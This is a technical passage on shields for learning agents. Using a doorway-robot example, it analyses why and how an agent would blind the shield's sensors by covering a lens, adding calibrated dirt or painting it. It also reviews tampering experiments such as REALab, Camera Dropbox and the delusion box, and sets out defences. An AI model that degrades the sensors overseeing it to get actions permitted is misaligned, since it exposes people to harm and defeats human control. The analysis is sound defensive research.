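This means someone with the first signal could produce the second by degrading it, without knowing the state. Suppose dirt on the lens turns half of the "person" reports into "clear" reports. $F$ then leaves each "clear" report alone and changes each "person" report to "clear" with probability 1/2. The detector now misses 55% of people instead of 10%, and a robot that follows the reading-based rule enters an occupied corridor on 11% of visits instead of 2%. If the lens always reads "clear", $F$ replaces every report with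 "clear". $F$ must be the same in every state because someone who knew the state could produce any signal from any other.

An action is interfering if another available action has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gives the human a strictly more informative signal. Because the effects must be the same, this definition excludes actions that block the view for a good reason. For example, if a robot raises its arm to catch a falling box and the arm hides the corridor, the action is interfering only if the robot could have caught the box just as well without blocking the view.

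This definition and the one by Everitt and colleagues can disagree:

- **Leaving a sensor unused.** Suppose that the doorway robot also has its error-free camera, looking is free and the corridor's occupancy does not change. Waiting for a detector report then counts as interference under the definition by Emmons and colleagues, because looking would have revealed more. So does leaving logging off, although that was the machine's default. They also have a version of the definition for whole policies, under which an assistant can interfere by not trying a door that it knows is locked, since trying it would have shown the human that it was locked.
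- **Swapping the labels.** Suppose the robot rewires the detector so that "person" and "clear" change places. The signal is as informative as before, because anyone who knows about the swap can reverse it. The rewiring is therefore not interference in this sense, but it is clearly outside any sensible intended range. A robot that follows the reading-based rule would enter on 220 of 1,000 visits, and a person would be in the corridor on 180 of those.
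- **Leaving a cover in place.** If the model's state records whether the lens is covered, then covering it changes the state, and an action that leaves it uncovered does not have the same effect. Taken literally, the definition applies to a hand held in front of the lens for one frame but not to a cloth that stays there.

Emmons and colleagues acknowledge some other weaknesses in the definition. It ignores what the human already knows, so hiding an unchanging fact that she has already seen may still count as interference. At the doorway, this could happen if an earlier look had shown the corridor to be clear, nobody could come in, and the robot then briefly blocked the camera. The definition also compares an action only with other single actions, not with a random mix of them. Emmons and colleagues consider these problems minor because they do not change the paper's main results.

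### The covered lens

Suppose the robot covers the detector's lens before every visit. The detector then always reads "no person", which the shield treats as "clear". The table gives the outcomes per 1,000 visits for a robot that enters whenever the reading-based rule allows it.

| | Intact lens | Covered lens |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 780 | 1,000 |
| Entries into an occupied corridor | 20 | 200 |
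| Waits outside a clear corridor | 40 | 0 |

Harmful entries rise from 2% of visits to 20%, which is how often the corridor is occupied. The robot has not broken the rule, because every entry followed a "clear" report. It also no longer waits for false alarms, which could give an agent rewarded for speed a reason to cover the lens. Requiring two "clear" reports in a row reduces the harmful entries to 2 when the lens is intact, but there are still 200 when it is covered.

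A Bayesian shield that does not know about the cover becomes more confident with every frame.

| "Clear" frames received | Shield's probability that a person is there | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 20% |

A stricter threshold only delays the robot. Even a shield that requires a 99.95% probability of a clear corridor lets it in after three frames.

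If the shield knows that the lens is covered, it uses the correct probabilities in Bayes' rule. A "clear" report is then certain whether or not a person is there, so

$$\Pr(\text{occupied} \mid \text{"clear"}) = \frac{1 \times 0.2}{1 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.8} = 0.2.$$

The belief stays at 20% however many frames arrive, and any reasonable threshold keeps the robot out.

Emmons and colleagues prove in general that a human who knows the game's model and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs about the state, even if the assistant interferes with her observations. Calibrated means that events to which she gives a probability of 20% happen 20% of the time. The proof treats the assistant as part of the environment. Each state of the enlarged model contains the whole sequence of world states so far, everything the assistant has observed and its last action. The assistant's policy supplies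 the probabilities of its actions, so the human can compute her beliefs by ordinary Bayesian updating. Interfering actions need no special treatment because the model already describes their effects. Interference can leave the human less certain, but it does not make her beliefs wrong on average, which is why Emmons and colleagues call it interference rather than deception.

The result also holds if the assistant changes its policy between rounds by a rule the human knows, or if she has only a calibrated prior over its possible policies. But calibration holds only on average over many cases. Suppose the robot covers the lens on one visit in 100, regardless of whether anyone is in the corridor, and the shield's model includes this frequency but the shield cannot tell which visits are affected. After two "clear" frames, the correct belief that a person is there is 0.55%, so a shield with a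 99% threshold lets the robot in. In 10,000 visits, the robot enters an occupied corridor about 40 times. About 20 of those entries occur on the 100 visits with a covered lens, where the risk is still 20%.

The condition that the policy be known is hard to meet for a learning agent, because its policy changes throughout training. The states of the enlarged model also grow longer with every step. Emmons and colleagues use "observing naively" for a human who takes observations at face value, such as someone who reads 37 degrees on a thermometer without considering that the assistant may have affected the reading. A shield with a fixed observation function also doesn't account for the agent's effect on readings, unless its designer adds the condition of the sensor to the model.

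### Which assumption fails in each shield

#### The support shield

The cover does no harm if the doorway detector is the support shield's only sensor. Even without the cover, the detector can miss a person, so a "clear" report never removes "occupied" from the support, and the robot stays outside either way.

The cover becomes dangerous when the model contains an observation that can rule a person out, such as an image from the error-free camera. Suppose the robot covers this camera and the image-processing software reports an empty corridor. Under the model, this observation is impossible if a person is there, so the support shrinks from {O, C} to {C} and the shield lets the robot enter. If this happens on every visit, 20% of entries are into an occupied corridor, although the theorem guarantees a probability of zero.

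The cover breaks the assumption that the model lists every observation possible in each state. In Carr and colleagues' model, observations depend only on the state, so the model accounts for the cover only if the state includes it.

A false image of an empty corridor can contradict the history. If the robot has just seen a person, the support is {O}, and the false image leaves no possible state, which can trigger a stop. The robot can avoid this by waiting once before it looks through the covered camera. The person might have left during the wait, so the support is {O, C} again, and the false image reduces it to {C}.

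Blinding a sensor is much less dangerous when the shield can detect the blinding. If the covered camera outputs "no image" and the model allows this observation in every state, the support stays at {O, C} and the shield blocks entry.

#### The conformal shield

The conformal guarantee assumes that new examples are exchangeable with the calibration examples. At the doorway, with a required probability of 90% and enough calibration data, the predicted set contains only the state that the detector reports. This set is correct on 94% of visits with an intact lens but on only 80% with a covered one, so the guarantee no longer holds when the lens is covered. All the errors are then missed people, and the shield lets the robot in each time.

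Scarbro and colleagues suggest a procedure that could help when the agent's behaviour changes, though they leave testing it to future work. The designer runs the shielded agent in simulation, uses the results as new calibration data, builds a new shield and repeats. If the agent already covers the lens during these runs, and the labels come from the simulator's true state, the new calibration data will include many cases where a person was present but not detected. At the doorway, the predicted set would then grow to {occupied, clear}, and the robot would get stuck instead of entering. The procedure would not help if the agent only started covering the lens after the last calibration.

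#### The interval shield

The interval shield assumes that the true error rates for each state lie inside the learned intervals. For the doorway detector, the interval for misses runs from 4.9% to 17.6%, but with its lens covered the detector misses 100% of people. After two "clear" reports, the shield calculates a worst-case probability of 0.990 that the corridor is clear, when the true probability is 0.8. More test data from an uncovered lens would narrow the intervals and push the shield's worst-case probability further above the true one.

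Scarbro and Mangal's shield allows error rates to change at every step, as long as they stay inside the intervals. A robot that sometimes has a little dirt on its lens would therefore remain within the guarantee if its miss rate never exceeded 17.6%, but the dirt that raised the miss rate to 55% would put it outside.

Separate error rates for each state protect the shield only against what Scarbro and Mangal call a *control-based shift*, in which a new policy changes how often the agent visits each state. A robot that covers its lens causes a *deployment shift*, in which those error rates change.

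A designer could restore the guarantee by widening the intervals to include a covered lens, which misses 100% of people. But in the worst case, a "clear" report would then lower the probability that the corridor is clear from 0.8 to 0.78, because a covered lens always reports "clear" and an intact one sometimes gives a false alarm. The shield would never let the robot in, even when the lens was intact.

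## When does an agent gain by interfering with sensors, and has it been observed?

Covering the lens lets the doorway robot enter more often, but whether the robot gains from this depends on its reward. Suppose it receives 1 for each entry and 0 for waiting, and the designer left people out of the reward because the shield is meant to protect them. Under the reading-based rule, the robot averages 0.78 per visit with an intact lens and 1.00 with a covered one. It therefore gains overall from covering the lens if doing so reduces its reward by less than 0.22 per visit.

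The robot gains more by covering the lens when the shield is stricter. If the rule requires two "clear" reports in a row, the robot earns only 0.724 per visit with an intact lens, and covering it adds 0.276. A shield that never blocked anything rewarding would give the robot no reason to cover the lens.

The designer could add a penalty $h$ for hitting a person. Covering the lens makes a difference only on visits when the detector would have reported a person, and someone is in the corridor on 82% of those. The robot then gains $1 - 0.82h$ on average from covering the lens on such a visit, so it loses by doing so once $h$ exceeds about 1.22. But safety then depends on the rewards again, which a shield is supposed to prevent.

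*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems, includes a similar case. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and a tile on the direct route stops it with probability 0.5. A button off the route disables the tile. In the version used by *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 if nothing stops the agent, while the route past the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. If an interrupted agent earns at most zero, the direct route earns at most 21 on average, so the agent gains at least 17 by pressing the button. The tile stops the agent at random, so it is not a shield, but the agent gains from disabling it in the same way.

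*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives a general model that covers shields. It adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to an MDP, which is the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. For a shield, this probability is zero for every blocked action. If the state includes the condition of the lens, the agent can change which actions the shield blocks. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that an agent whose actions are modified generally does worse if it ignores how the modification works.

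### Learning to lift the block by accident

An agent can learn to disable a shield without knowing that it exists. Suppose the robot sometimes drives through a puddle on its way to the doorway, and the splash covers the lens. With the lens covered, the robot enters more often and earns more reward. A standard learning algorithm then raises its estimate of the value of driving through the puddle, and the robot does it more often. The shield doesn't intervene because its model doesn't classify driving through a puddle as unsafe.

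How easily an agent comes to tamper with its sensors depends partly on how much a single action can do. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that tampering may require a rare sequence of small movements but only one high-level instruction. For example, a robot that can choose "hang up the cloth" as one action may hang it over a lens early on, while a robot that controls each motor separately is unlikely to do so by chance.

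An agent that blinds its shield may also be unprepared for acting without one, like the agents whose shield Carr and colleagues removed suddenly.

### Tracing the path from action to reward

A *causal influence diagram* shows whether an agent could have a reason to influence some part of its environment. Its nodes represent the agent's decisions, its reward and other relevant facts, and an arrow means that one thing can affect another. If the robot decides only whether to cover the lens and then enters whenever the shield permits, the diagram contains the path

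$$\text{decision} \to \text{lens} \to \text{report} \to \text{permission} \to \text{entry} \to \text{reward}.$$

A separate arrow runs from the corridor's occupancy to the report.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proves a result for diagrams with one decision. Once the arrows that carry useless information to the decision are removed, a diagram is compatible with an incentive to control a node exactly when a path of arrows leads from that node to the reward. The agent must also be able to affect the node. The lens, the report and the permission meet both conditions. The occupancy does not, because no arrow leads to it from the robot's decision.

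An arrow in the diagram shows only that an effect is possible. In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues stress that a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. At the doorway, the gain of 0.22 per visit proves that the incentive exists. If the lens is out of the robot's reach, the first arrow disappears, and the robot has no reason to try to cover the lens, whatever the payoffs.

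### When blinding the shield also blinds the agent

If the robot uses the detector's report to decide whether to enter, the report also affects the reward through the robot's own choice. The robot then has a reason to keep the report accurate, but it still has a reason to make the report "clear" so that the shield permits entry.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for entering a clear corridor and loses 5 for entering an occupied one. It either shares the shield's detector or has its own error-free camera. The table shows the robot's best average reward per visit.

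| What the robot can see | Detector intact | Detector covered |
|---|---|---|
| Only the shield's detector | 0.66 | 0 |
| Its own camera | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Without a camera, the robot loses by covering the detector because it can no longer tell when to enter. Entering blindly would lose 0.2 per visit on average, so its best choice is to wait. With a camera, the robot gains by covering the detector because it loses no information and avoids the detector's false alarms. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about reward functions. An agent has less incentive to tamper with the reward function's observations when it shares them than when it has separate observations.

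Sharing a sensor between the agent and the shield discourages interference only if the agent needs the information at the same time as the shield. If the robot earns 1 for every entry, whether or not anyone is inside, it gains 0.22 by covering a shared detector. A robot that steers by a shared camera could cover it while the shield checks the corridor, then uncover it to drive.

### The delusion box

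Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider an agent with complete control over its own inputs. At every step, the agent chooses a program, called the *delusion box*, that can replace whatever the world sends to the agent's sensors with any output, without penalty.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, between 0 and 1, as part of its input, so it can set the reward to 1 permanently. Suppose it believes with probability $p$ that the box exists, and it earns $\bar{r}$ on average without using it. Using the box earns more than $p$, while not using it earns less than $p\bar{r} + (1-p)$. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

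$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}.$$

With an average reward of 0.78, the agent needs to be at most 82% sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would generate the observations that meet the goal, and an agent rewarded for predicting its inputs would make them predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box consistently, because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it made up. The arguments are informal and concern ideal agents that no computer could run.

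The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents lose sight of their surroundings when they use the box, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can change only its reward and leave the rest of its input intact. If the box altered only a shield's input, no agent would have to give up information to use it. Even the knowledge-seeking agent might then have a reason to use it, because a shield that keeps the agent out of the corridor also keeps it from learning what is inside.

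### Why a helpful assistant might interfere

Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons why an AI assistant may interfere with a human's observations even if it shares her goals exactly.

An assistant may gain by interfering when it knows something that it cannot tell the user. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions work with her other software, but it can only hide entries from the list. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions so that she picks one that works. It would not need to hide anything if it could tell her which versions work, or if it had no information that she lacks. Hiding versions also stops counting as interference if the definition considers the assistant's whole policy, because a user who knows that policy learns more from the filtered list than from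 the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the user and one for the assistant, that avoids interference in this broader sense.

The doorway robot with its own camera is in a similar position. When the detector raises a false alarm, the robot can see that the corridor is clear but cannot send that information to the shield. Covering the detector raises the robot's average reward from 0.76 to 0.80 without harming anyone. A designer could remove this incentive by connecting the camera to the shield, but the shield would then rely on a camera that the robot can also cover.

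An assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose a user must choose between two computers, both built for ordinary processing. The assistant makes one look as if it were built for graphics processing and watches which one she picks, because it will later have to make such choices for her. This reason disappears if the user and the assistant can exchange messages freely. It hardly applies to a shield with a fixed rule, which has no preferences to discover.

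The last reason is that people make mistakes, particularly when the options seem similar. In another example, a user chooses between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual reveals the exact values, while a summary reveals only which setting is better, making it worth 4 on average. Emmons and colleagues assume that the odds of choosing the better setting are $e^{\beta d}$ to 1, where $d$ is the difference in expected value and $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses. With $\beta = 1$, she earns

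$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 \times 0.731 + 7 \times 0.999\right) \approx 3.86$$

on average with the manual, and $4 \times 0.982 \approx 3.93$ with the summary. The summary helps because it prevents the close decisions in which she often errs.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The user sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant can also hide products from the user. They estimated the average payoff in each setting from 30,000 trials. When the user chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four products, making the choice for her. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the payoff. The more it knew, the more it gained from hiding products, up to a limit.

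When a user always picks the highest number she sees, hiding products from her helps only up to a point. If the assistant knows the second number for all five products, the average payoff is 1.33 with nothing hidden. It rises to 1.42 if the assistant hides the two or three products with the lowest second numbers, but falls back to 1.33 if it hides four, because the user's own information then no longer affects the choice.

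### What trained agents have done

In a well-known case of spoofing, a simulated robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human judgments. DeepMind (2017) describes the method, in which people's feedback trains a neural network to predict rewards, and the agent learns from those predictions. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The camera worked normally. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge the hand's position.

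REALab, a simulated 3D environment, tests tampering directly. It stores the agent's feedback in the positions of movable blocks. For example, the distance between two blocks can represent the current reward. The agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later ones.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents there to collect apples worth 1 or 10 points each. They counted an episode as tampered with if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent tampered in 78% of episodes. It went straight to the blocks, ignored the apples, and averaged a true score of 1.0. An agent trained with a secure reward signal scored 14.8.

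The secure agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, but it still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge having no principled way to distinguish deliberate tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism intact. They recommend comparing an agent's tampering and score with a baseline agent's.

In *Camera Dropbox*, a grid world introduced in *MONA* (2025), an agent is meant to push only one box into a hole while a camera monitors it. If it blocks the camera with another box, it avoids a monitoring penalty and can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the experiment and reports a 91.5% rate of this behaviour under ordinary reinforcement learning. The original study mainly used value iteration, which calculates the value of each state in a small problem, so its results are better evidence that blocking the camera increases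 the agent's reward than that a robot would discover this by chance.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language-model agents in several of the older grid worlds, including one in which an agent can use a bucket to make every tomato plant look watered instead of watering the plants.

In these cases, agents altered feedback or avoided a penalty. A limited search found no experiment that trains an agent under a shield whose sensor the agent can alter. Camera Dropbox comes closest, but its camera triggers a penalty and doesn't block actions.

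### Changing what the agent is rewarded for

Designers can try to remove the incentive by changing the reward, but most such changes are meant to stop an agent from faking success, not from evading a shield. A robot rewarded only for actually reaching the far end cannot gain from a fake arrival, but it still gains from covering the lens if the shield is in its way. To protect a shield, the reward must also account for harm or interference.

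#### Rewards based on the history

A reward function that takes all past actions and observations as input can withhold reward from an agent that has interfered with its sensors. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably performs the task, because the function can reward the agent only for following that policy. They consider this impractical, since a designer who already knew the policy could program it directly. A more useful function would identify success in histories that the designer had not foreseen. In the doorway example, it could withhold reward after the action "cover the lens", but it might not classify driving through a puddle as interference.

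#### Rewards based on beliefs

Everitt and colleagues also discuss Hibbard's proposal to base rewards on the agent's belief about the true state. If the robot knows it has covered the lens, it still assigns a probability of 0.2 to the corridor being occupied, and a reward that falls as this probability rises would make entering less attractive.

The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is complete. The agent must also have no reason to manipulate the model that produces its beliefs. If it expects the designer to update that model, it may try to preserve the current one, because a different model could lead it to pursue a different objective later. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the agent plan as if its current model will stay in use.

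The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this requirement but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

#### Approving one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues use a supervisor who scores actions by their long-term consequences. In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and learns from the supervisor's score for the other.

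Suppose the supervisor scores waiting at 1 and covering the lens at −1, but covering the lens also adds 10 to any score the agent receives at that step. An agent scored on the action it takes receives 1 for waiting and 9 for covering, so it learns to cover the lens. With decoupled approval, an agent that covers the lens half the time receives the extra 10 equally often whichever action the supervisor scores. This adds 5 to both average scores, making them 6 for waiting and 4 for covering, so the agent learns to wait.

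The table gives the results in REALab. The two approval agents use policy gradients, a method that directly adjusts the probability of each action.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
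| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

With Q-learning, another learning method, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The tampering penalty relied on a learned detector that caught every case of tampering in a test on a separate agent. But an agent trained against this detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered without triggering the detector's cutoff in 46% of episodes.

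These results depend on an idealised supervisor, a neural network that had learned from the true rewards. The theory also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action. A covered lens can break this assumption, because a supervisor who relied on the detector would score "enter" higher when the lens was covered but would have no reason to raise the score for "wait". The robot could then learn to enter when it should wait.

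#### Looking only a few steps ahead

Even without decoupling, approval training reduced tampering in REALab, because the agent maximised its score one step at a time. It did not go out of its way to create opportunities to tamper, but collected apples as intended until it came close to a block and then tampered.

*MONA* uses the same idea. The agent plans only a few steps ahead, while a supervisor with more foresight scores its actions. In Camera Dropbox, blocking the camera pays off only later, and in the reproduction the agent blocked it at a rate of 0.0% under MONA with ideal approval. The approval must come from the supervisor's foresight. If it is based closely on the agent's outcomes, the method approaches ordinary reinforcement learning, and the incentive to block the camera returns.

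At the doorway, a robot trained this way would get no credit for covering the lens now so that it can enter at the next step. But this protection depends on how the designer defines an action. If "cover the lens and go through" is a single action, the robot can gain from it immediately, and only the supervisor's disapproval would discourage it.

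## Can a shield stay safe by modelling interference with its sensors?

A designer can try to remove the robot's reason to cover the lens by changing the reward. The designer can instead leave the reward alone and change the shield's model so that covering the lens no longer gets the robot through the door.

### Making the lens part of the state

A *sensor mode* is a variable in the state that records whether a sensor is intact, blinded or reporting falsely. With a mode for the lens, the robot at the doorway has four possible states instead of two. O still means the corridor is occupied and C that it is clear, both with the lens uncovered. O′ and C′ are the corresponding states with the lens covered. Covering the lens is now a transition from O to O′ or from C to C′.

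This helps because the avoid theorem by Carr and colleagues still holds if the model has extra transitions, but not if its list of possible observations is wrong, as it is when the cover isn't modelled. If the state includes the cover, O and O′ have different lists of possible reports, and both are correct. The designer then only has to make sure that the model contains every transition that can change the mode.

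Suppose the detector never misses a person but still raises a false alarm in 5% of clear corridors. The corridor is occupied on 20% of visits, nobody comes or goes, and the robot starts with the support {O, C}.

- **The lens is uncovered.** A "clear" report rules out O, so the support becomes {C} and the robot may enter. A "person" report leaves {O, C}, and the robot has to wait.
- **The lens is covered, but the model has no modes.** The detector reports "clear", the support becomes {C}, and the robot may enter. On 20% of visits, someone is inside.
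- **The lens is covered, and the model has modes.** Covering the lens changes the support to {O′, C′}. Both states produce the report "clear", so the support stays the same. Entering from O′ would put the robot in the corridor with a person, so the shield blocks it.

The table gives the outcomes per 1,000 visits for a robot that gets one report per visit and enters whenever it may.

| | Entries | Entries into an occupied corridor | Waits outside a clear corridor |
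|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered lens | 760 | 0 | 40 |
| Covered lens, cover missing from the model | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Covered lens, cover in the model | 0 | 0 | 800 |

A robot that receives a reward of 1 for each entry averages 0.76 per visit if it leaves the lens uncovered. Covering the lens raises the average to 1.00 under the first model and lowers it to zero under the second.

Under the second model, covering the lens does not by itself prevent the robot from entering. If the robot gets a "clear" report through the uncovered lens and then covers the lens, the support changes from {C} to {C′}, and the robot may still enter. This is correct because nobody can have come in.

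The model also works when the robot's action has an uncertain effect on the lens. If driving through a puddle may splash mud over the lens, all four states are possible afterwards. A "clear" report removes only O, so the shield still blocks entry. But a "person" report removes O′ and C′, because a covered lens never produces one. If the next report is "clear", only C remains, and the shield allows entry. In a clear corridor, the "person" report that shows the lens is uncovered has to be a false alarm, which happens once in 20 reports on average.

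### A larger support never allows more actions

The example has a general form. The argument below is a derivation from the definitions, not a theorem quoted from a paper.

Let $\text{post}(B, a, o)$ be the support that follows from $B$ after action $a$ and observation $o$. A maximal support shield allows $a$ at $B$ exactly when $\text{post}(B, a, o)$ is winning for every observation $o$ that can occur. Suppose the shield allows $a$ at a support $D$ with $B \subseteq D$.

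1. Any state that can follow from a member of $B$ can follow from the same member of $D$. Therefore $\text{post}(B, a, o) \subseteq \text{post}(D, a, o)$.
2. Since the shield allows $a$ at $D$, every support $\text{post}(D, a, o)$ that can occur is winning.
3. Every non-empty subset of a winning support is winning, as Junges and colleagues prove. Every support $\text{post}(B, a, o)$ that can occur is therefore winning too, and the shield allows $a$ at $B$.

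So an agent can never gain an action by enlarging its support.

The case of the lens needs one more step, because covering the lens changes the states, so {O′, C′} is not a superset of {C}. Suppose the cover affects only the reports. A robot with an uncovered lens can then act as if the lens were covered by treating every report as "clear". If some policy is certain to succeed from {O′, C′}, the robot can follow the same policy from {O, C} and ignore its reports for as long as the policy would have kept the lens covered. The shield therefore allows everything at {O, C} that it allows at {O′, C′}, and by the proof above it allows the same at {C}. The same step works for any blinding that fits the definition by Emmons and colleagues, in which someone could produce the worse signal by degrading the better one.

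Looking therefore leaves the robot with at least as many allowed actions as blinding itself, whichever report it gets. Because this holds for every report and not only on average, the robot has no incentive to blind the shield to get more actions allowed.

The result depends on two conditions. First, covering the lens must have no other effect. If the robot blocks the lens by parking a trolley across the corridor's other entrance, the trolley may also keep people out, which could justify allowing more actions. Second, the shield must use the whole winning region. The SAT-based method can miss part of it, and might miss {O, C} but not {O′, C′}. Covering the lens could then make the shield allow an action it would otherwise block. A designer can fix this by adding the uncovered counterpart of every covered support in the region, along with that counterpart's subsets, because the imitation argument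 shows that they are all winning.

### A threshold shield can reward blinding

No such result holds for threshold shields, even if the model describes the cover perfectly.

This example uses the original detector, which misses 10% of people and raises a false alarm in 5% of clear corridors. A person is now in the corridor on only 4% of visits. The shield allows entry if the probability of meeting a person is at most 5%. The detector reports once, as the robot arrives.

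With the lens uncovered, the probability of a "clear" report is

$$0.1 \times 0.04 + 0.95 \times 0.96 = 0.004 + 0.912 = 0.916,$$

and the probability that someone is there after such a report is $0.004 / 0.916 \approx 0.4\%$. The robot may enter. After a "person" report, the probability is $0.036 / 0.084 \approx 43\%$, and the shield blocks entry.

With the lens covered, the report carries no information. The shield's model includes the cover, so its belief correctly stays at 4%. This is below the limit, so the shield lets the robot enter every time.

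| Per 1,000 visits | Lens uncovered | Lens covered |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 916 | 1,000 |
| Entries into an occupied corridor | 4 | 40 |
| Waits outside a clear corridor | 48 | 0 |

Harm rises from 0.4% to 4% of visits, even though the shield stays within its stated limit throughout. Its beliefs are also calibrated in the sense used by Emmons and colleagues, because a person is there on 4% of the visits with a covered lens. A robot that receives a reward of 1 per entry gains 0.084 per visit by covering the lens.

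The shield by Scarbro and Mangal gives the same answer. If the designer knows the error rates and the condition of the lens exactly, only one belief is consistent with the history. Under that belief, the corridor is clear with probability 0.96, which passes a threshold of 0.95. Their theorem still holds, because it sets a minimum level of safety for each action and does not require the agent to keep the evidence that would have revealed the dangerous cases.

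This happens because the belief before a report equals the average of the beliefs that can follow it, weighted by how likely each report is. Here, $0.916 \times 0.4\% + 0.084 \times 43\%$ is about 4%. If the average is below the limit but one of the possible reports would push the belief above it, an agent gains permission by preventing the report from arriving. The agent doesn't need to touch the sensor if it can enter before the detector reports.

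When the corridor is occupied on 20% of visits, the robot gains nothing by covering the sensor completely, because the belief stays at 20% and the shield blocks entry. It can still gain from a little dirt. Suppose the dirt turns 11% of "person" reports into "clear" reports, and the model includes this. Per 1,000 visits, the robot then gets 804 "clear" reports instead of 780, and a person is present for 40 of them instead of 20. The risk after a "clear" report is 4.95%, just inside the limit, so the robot enters 24 more times and the number of harmful entries doubles. With the heavier dirt described earlier, which hides half of the "person" reports, the risk after a "clear" report would be 12%, and the shield would always block entry. The robot therefore gains most from the amount of dirt that raises the risk exactly to the limit. A learning agent would not have to calculate this amount, since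 its reward would rise as it added dirt until the risk exceeded the limit.

#### Charging for risk

Part of the problem is that the limit resets with each action. Könighofer and colleagues describe a system in which one action is always safe and another leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification permits a total risk of 0.1 over four steps. A shield that checks only whether the agent could still behave safely from now on allows the risky action every time. An agent that takes it four times fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$.

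Könighofer and colleagues contrast this with permissive policies, which also count risks that the agent has already taken. At the quiet doorway, counting past risks would reverse the incentive. Suppose the shield adds up the risk of each entry and blocks any entry that would take the total above 10%. A robot that covers its lens adds 4% per entry and can enter twice, while one that looks adds about 0.44% per entry and can enter 22 times. They warn that permissive policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they penalise an agent for risks that did no harm, though in this example that penalty makes looking worthwhile.

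### Forbidding the interference itself

Once the mode is part of the state, a designer can also write rules about it. The simplest rule is to add every state with a covered lens to the states the shield must avoid. The shield then blocks "cover the lens" for the same reason it blocks entering an occupied corridor, and also blocks driving through a puddle that might splash the lens.

Forbidding a covered lens fails if something other than the robot can cover it. If rain can splash the lens at any moment, no policy can guarantee that it stays uncovered, so the winning region is empty and the robot cannot even wait. A weaker rule allows the lens to be covered but forbids entry while it is.

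The designer of a threshold shield still has to decide what the shield does when the mode is uncertain. Suppose the robot is allowed to enter if the probability of a covered lens is at most 5%, and the puddle splashes the lens 3% of the time. The robot can then drive through the puddle before every visit and still be allowed to enter, so the threshold on the mode has the same weakness as the shield's original threshold.

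A designer could avoid this by having the shield use supports for the sensor mode and probabilities for ordinary errors. The shield would allow entry only if the history rules out every mode except "intact", the detector has reported, and the resulting risk is below the limit. A robot that covered or dirtied its lens would not be allowed to enter, but the detector's 10% miss rate would not keep a robot waiting forever. This design is hypothetical, and it works only if the history can establish that the sensor is intact.

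#### Cloth and paint

A reach-avoid specification forbids some interference without any special rule. Suppose the robot has to reach the far end of the corridor. People may leave while it waits, but nobody can come in. The detector again never misses a person. The robot can hang a removable cloth over the lens or paint the lens permanently. Before the robot has received a "clear" report, the two kinds of shield treat its actions as follows.

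| Action | Avoid-only shield | Reach-avoid shield |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a report | allowed | allowed |
| Hang up the cloth | allowed | allowed |
| Paint the lens | allowed | blocked |
| Enter | blocked | blocked |

After painting the lens, the robot can never rule out a person. It can wait safely, which satisfies the avoid-only shield, but no sequence of allowed actions is certain to get it safely to the far end. The algorithm therefore removes the painted support and then blocks the action that leads to it. The cloth is different because the robot can take it down and look.

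Junges and colleagues call a set of supports *deadlock-free* if the agent always has an action that keeps it inside the set. They call the set *productive* if every support in it also has a path to the target that stays inside the set. The painted support belongs to a deadlock-free set but not to a productive one.

The shield stops protecting the sensor once the robot no longer needs it. After the detector reports "clear" through an unpainted lens, the robot can enter even if it then paints the lens, so the reach-avoid shield allows the painting. If other robots use the same detector, the designer has to include their needs in the specification.

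A reach-avoid shield still needs an exact list of transitions. If the model includes a transition in which the robot removes the cloth, but the cloth is actually glued on, the shield allows the robot to hang it up. The robot stays safe but may never reach its goal.

### More supports, and sometimes no way in

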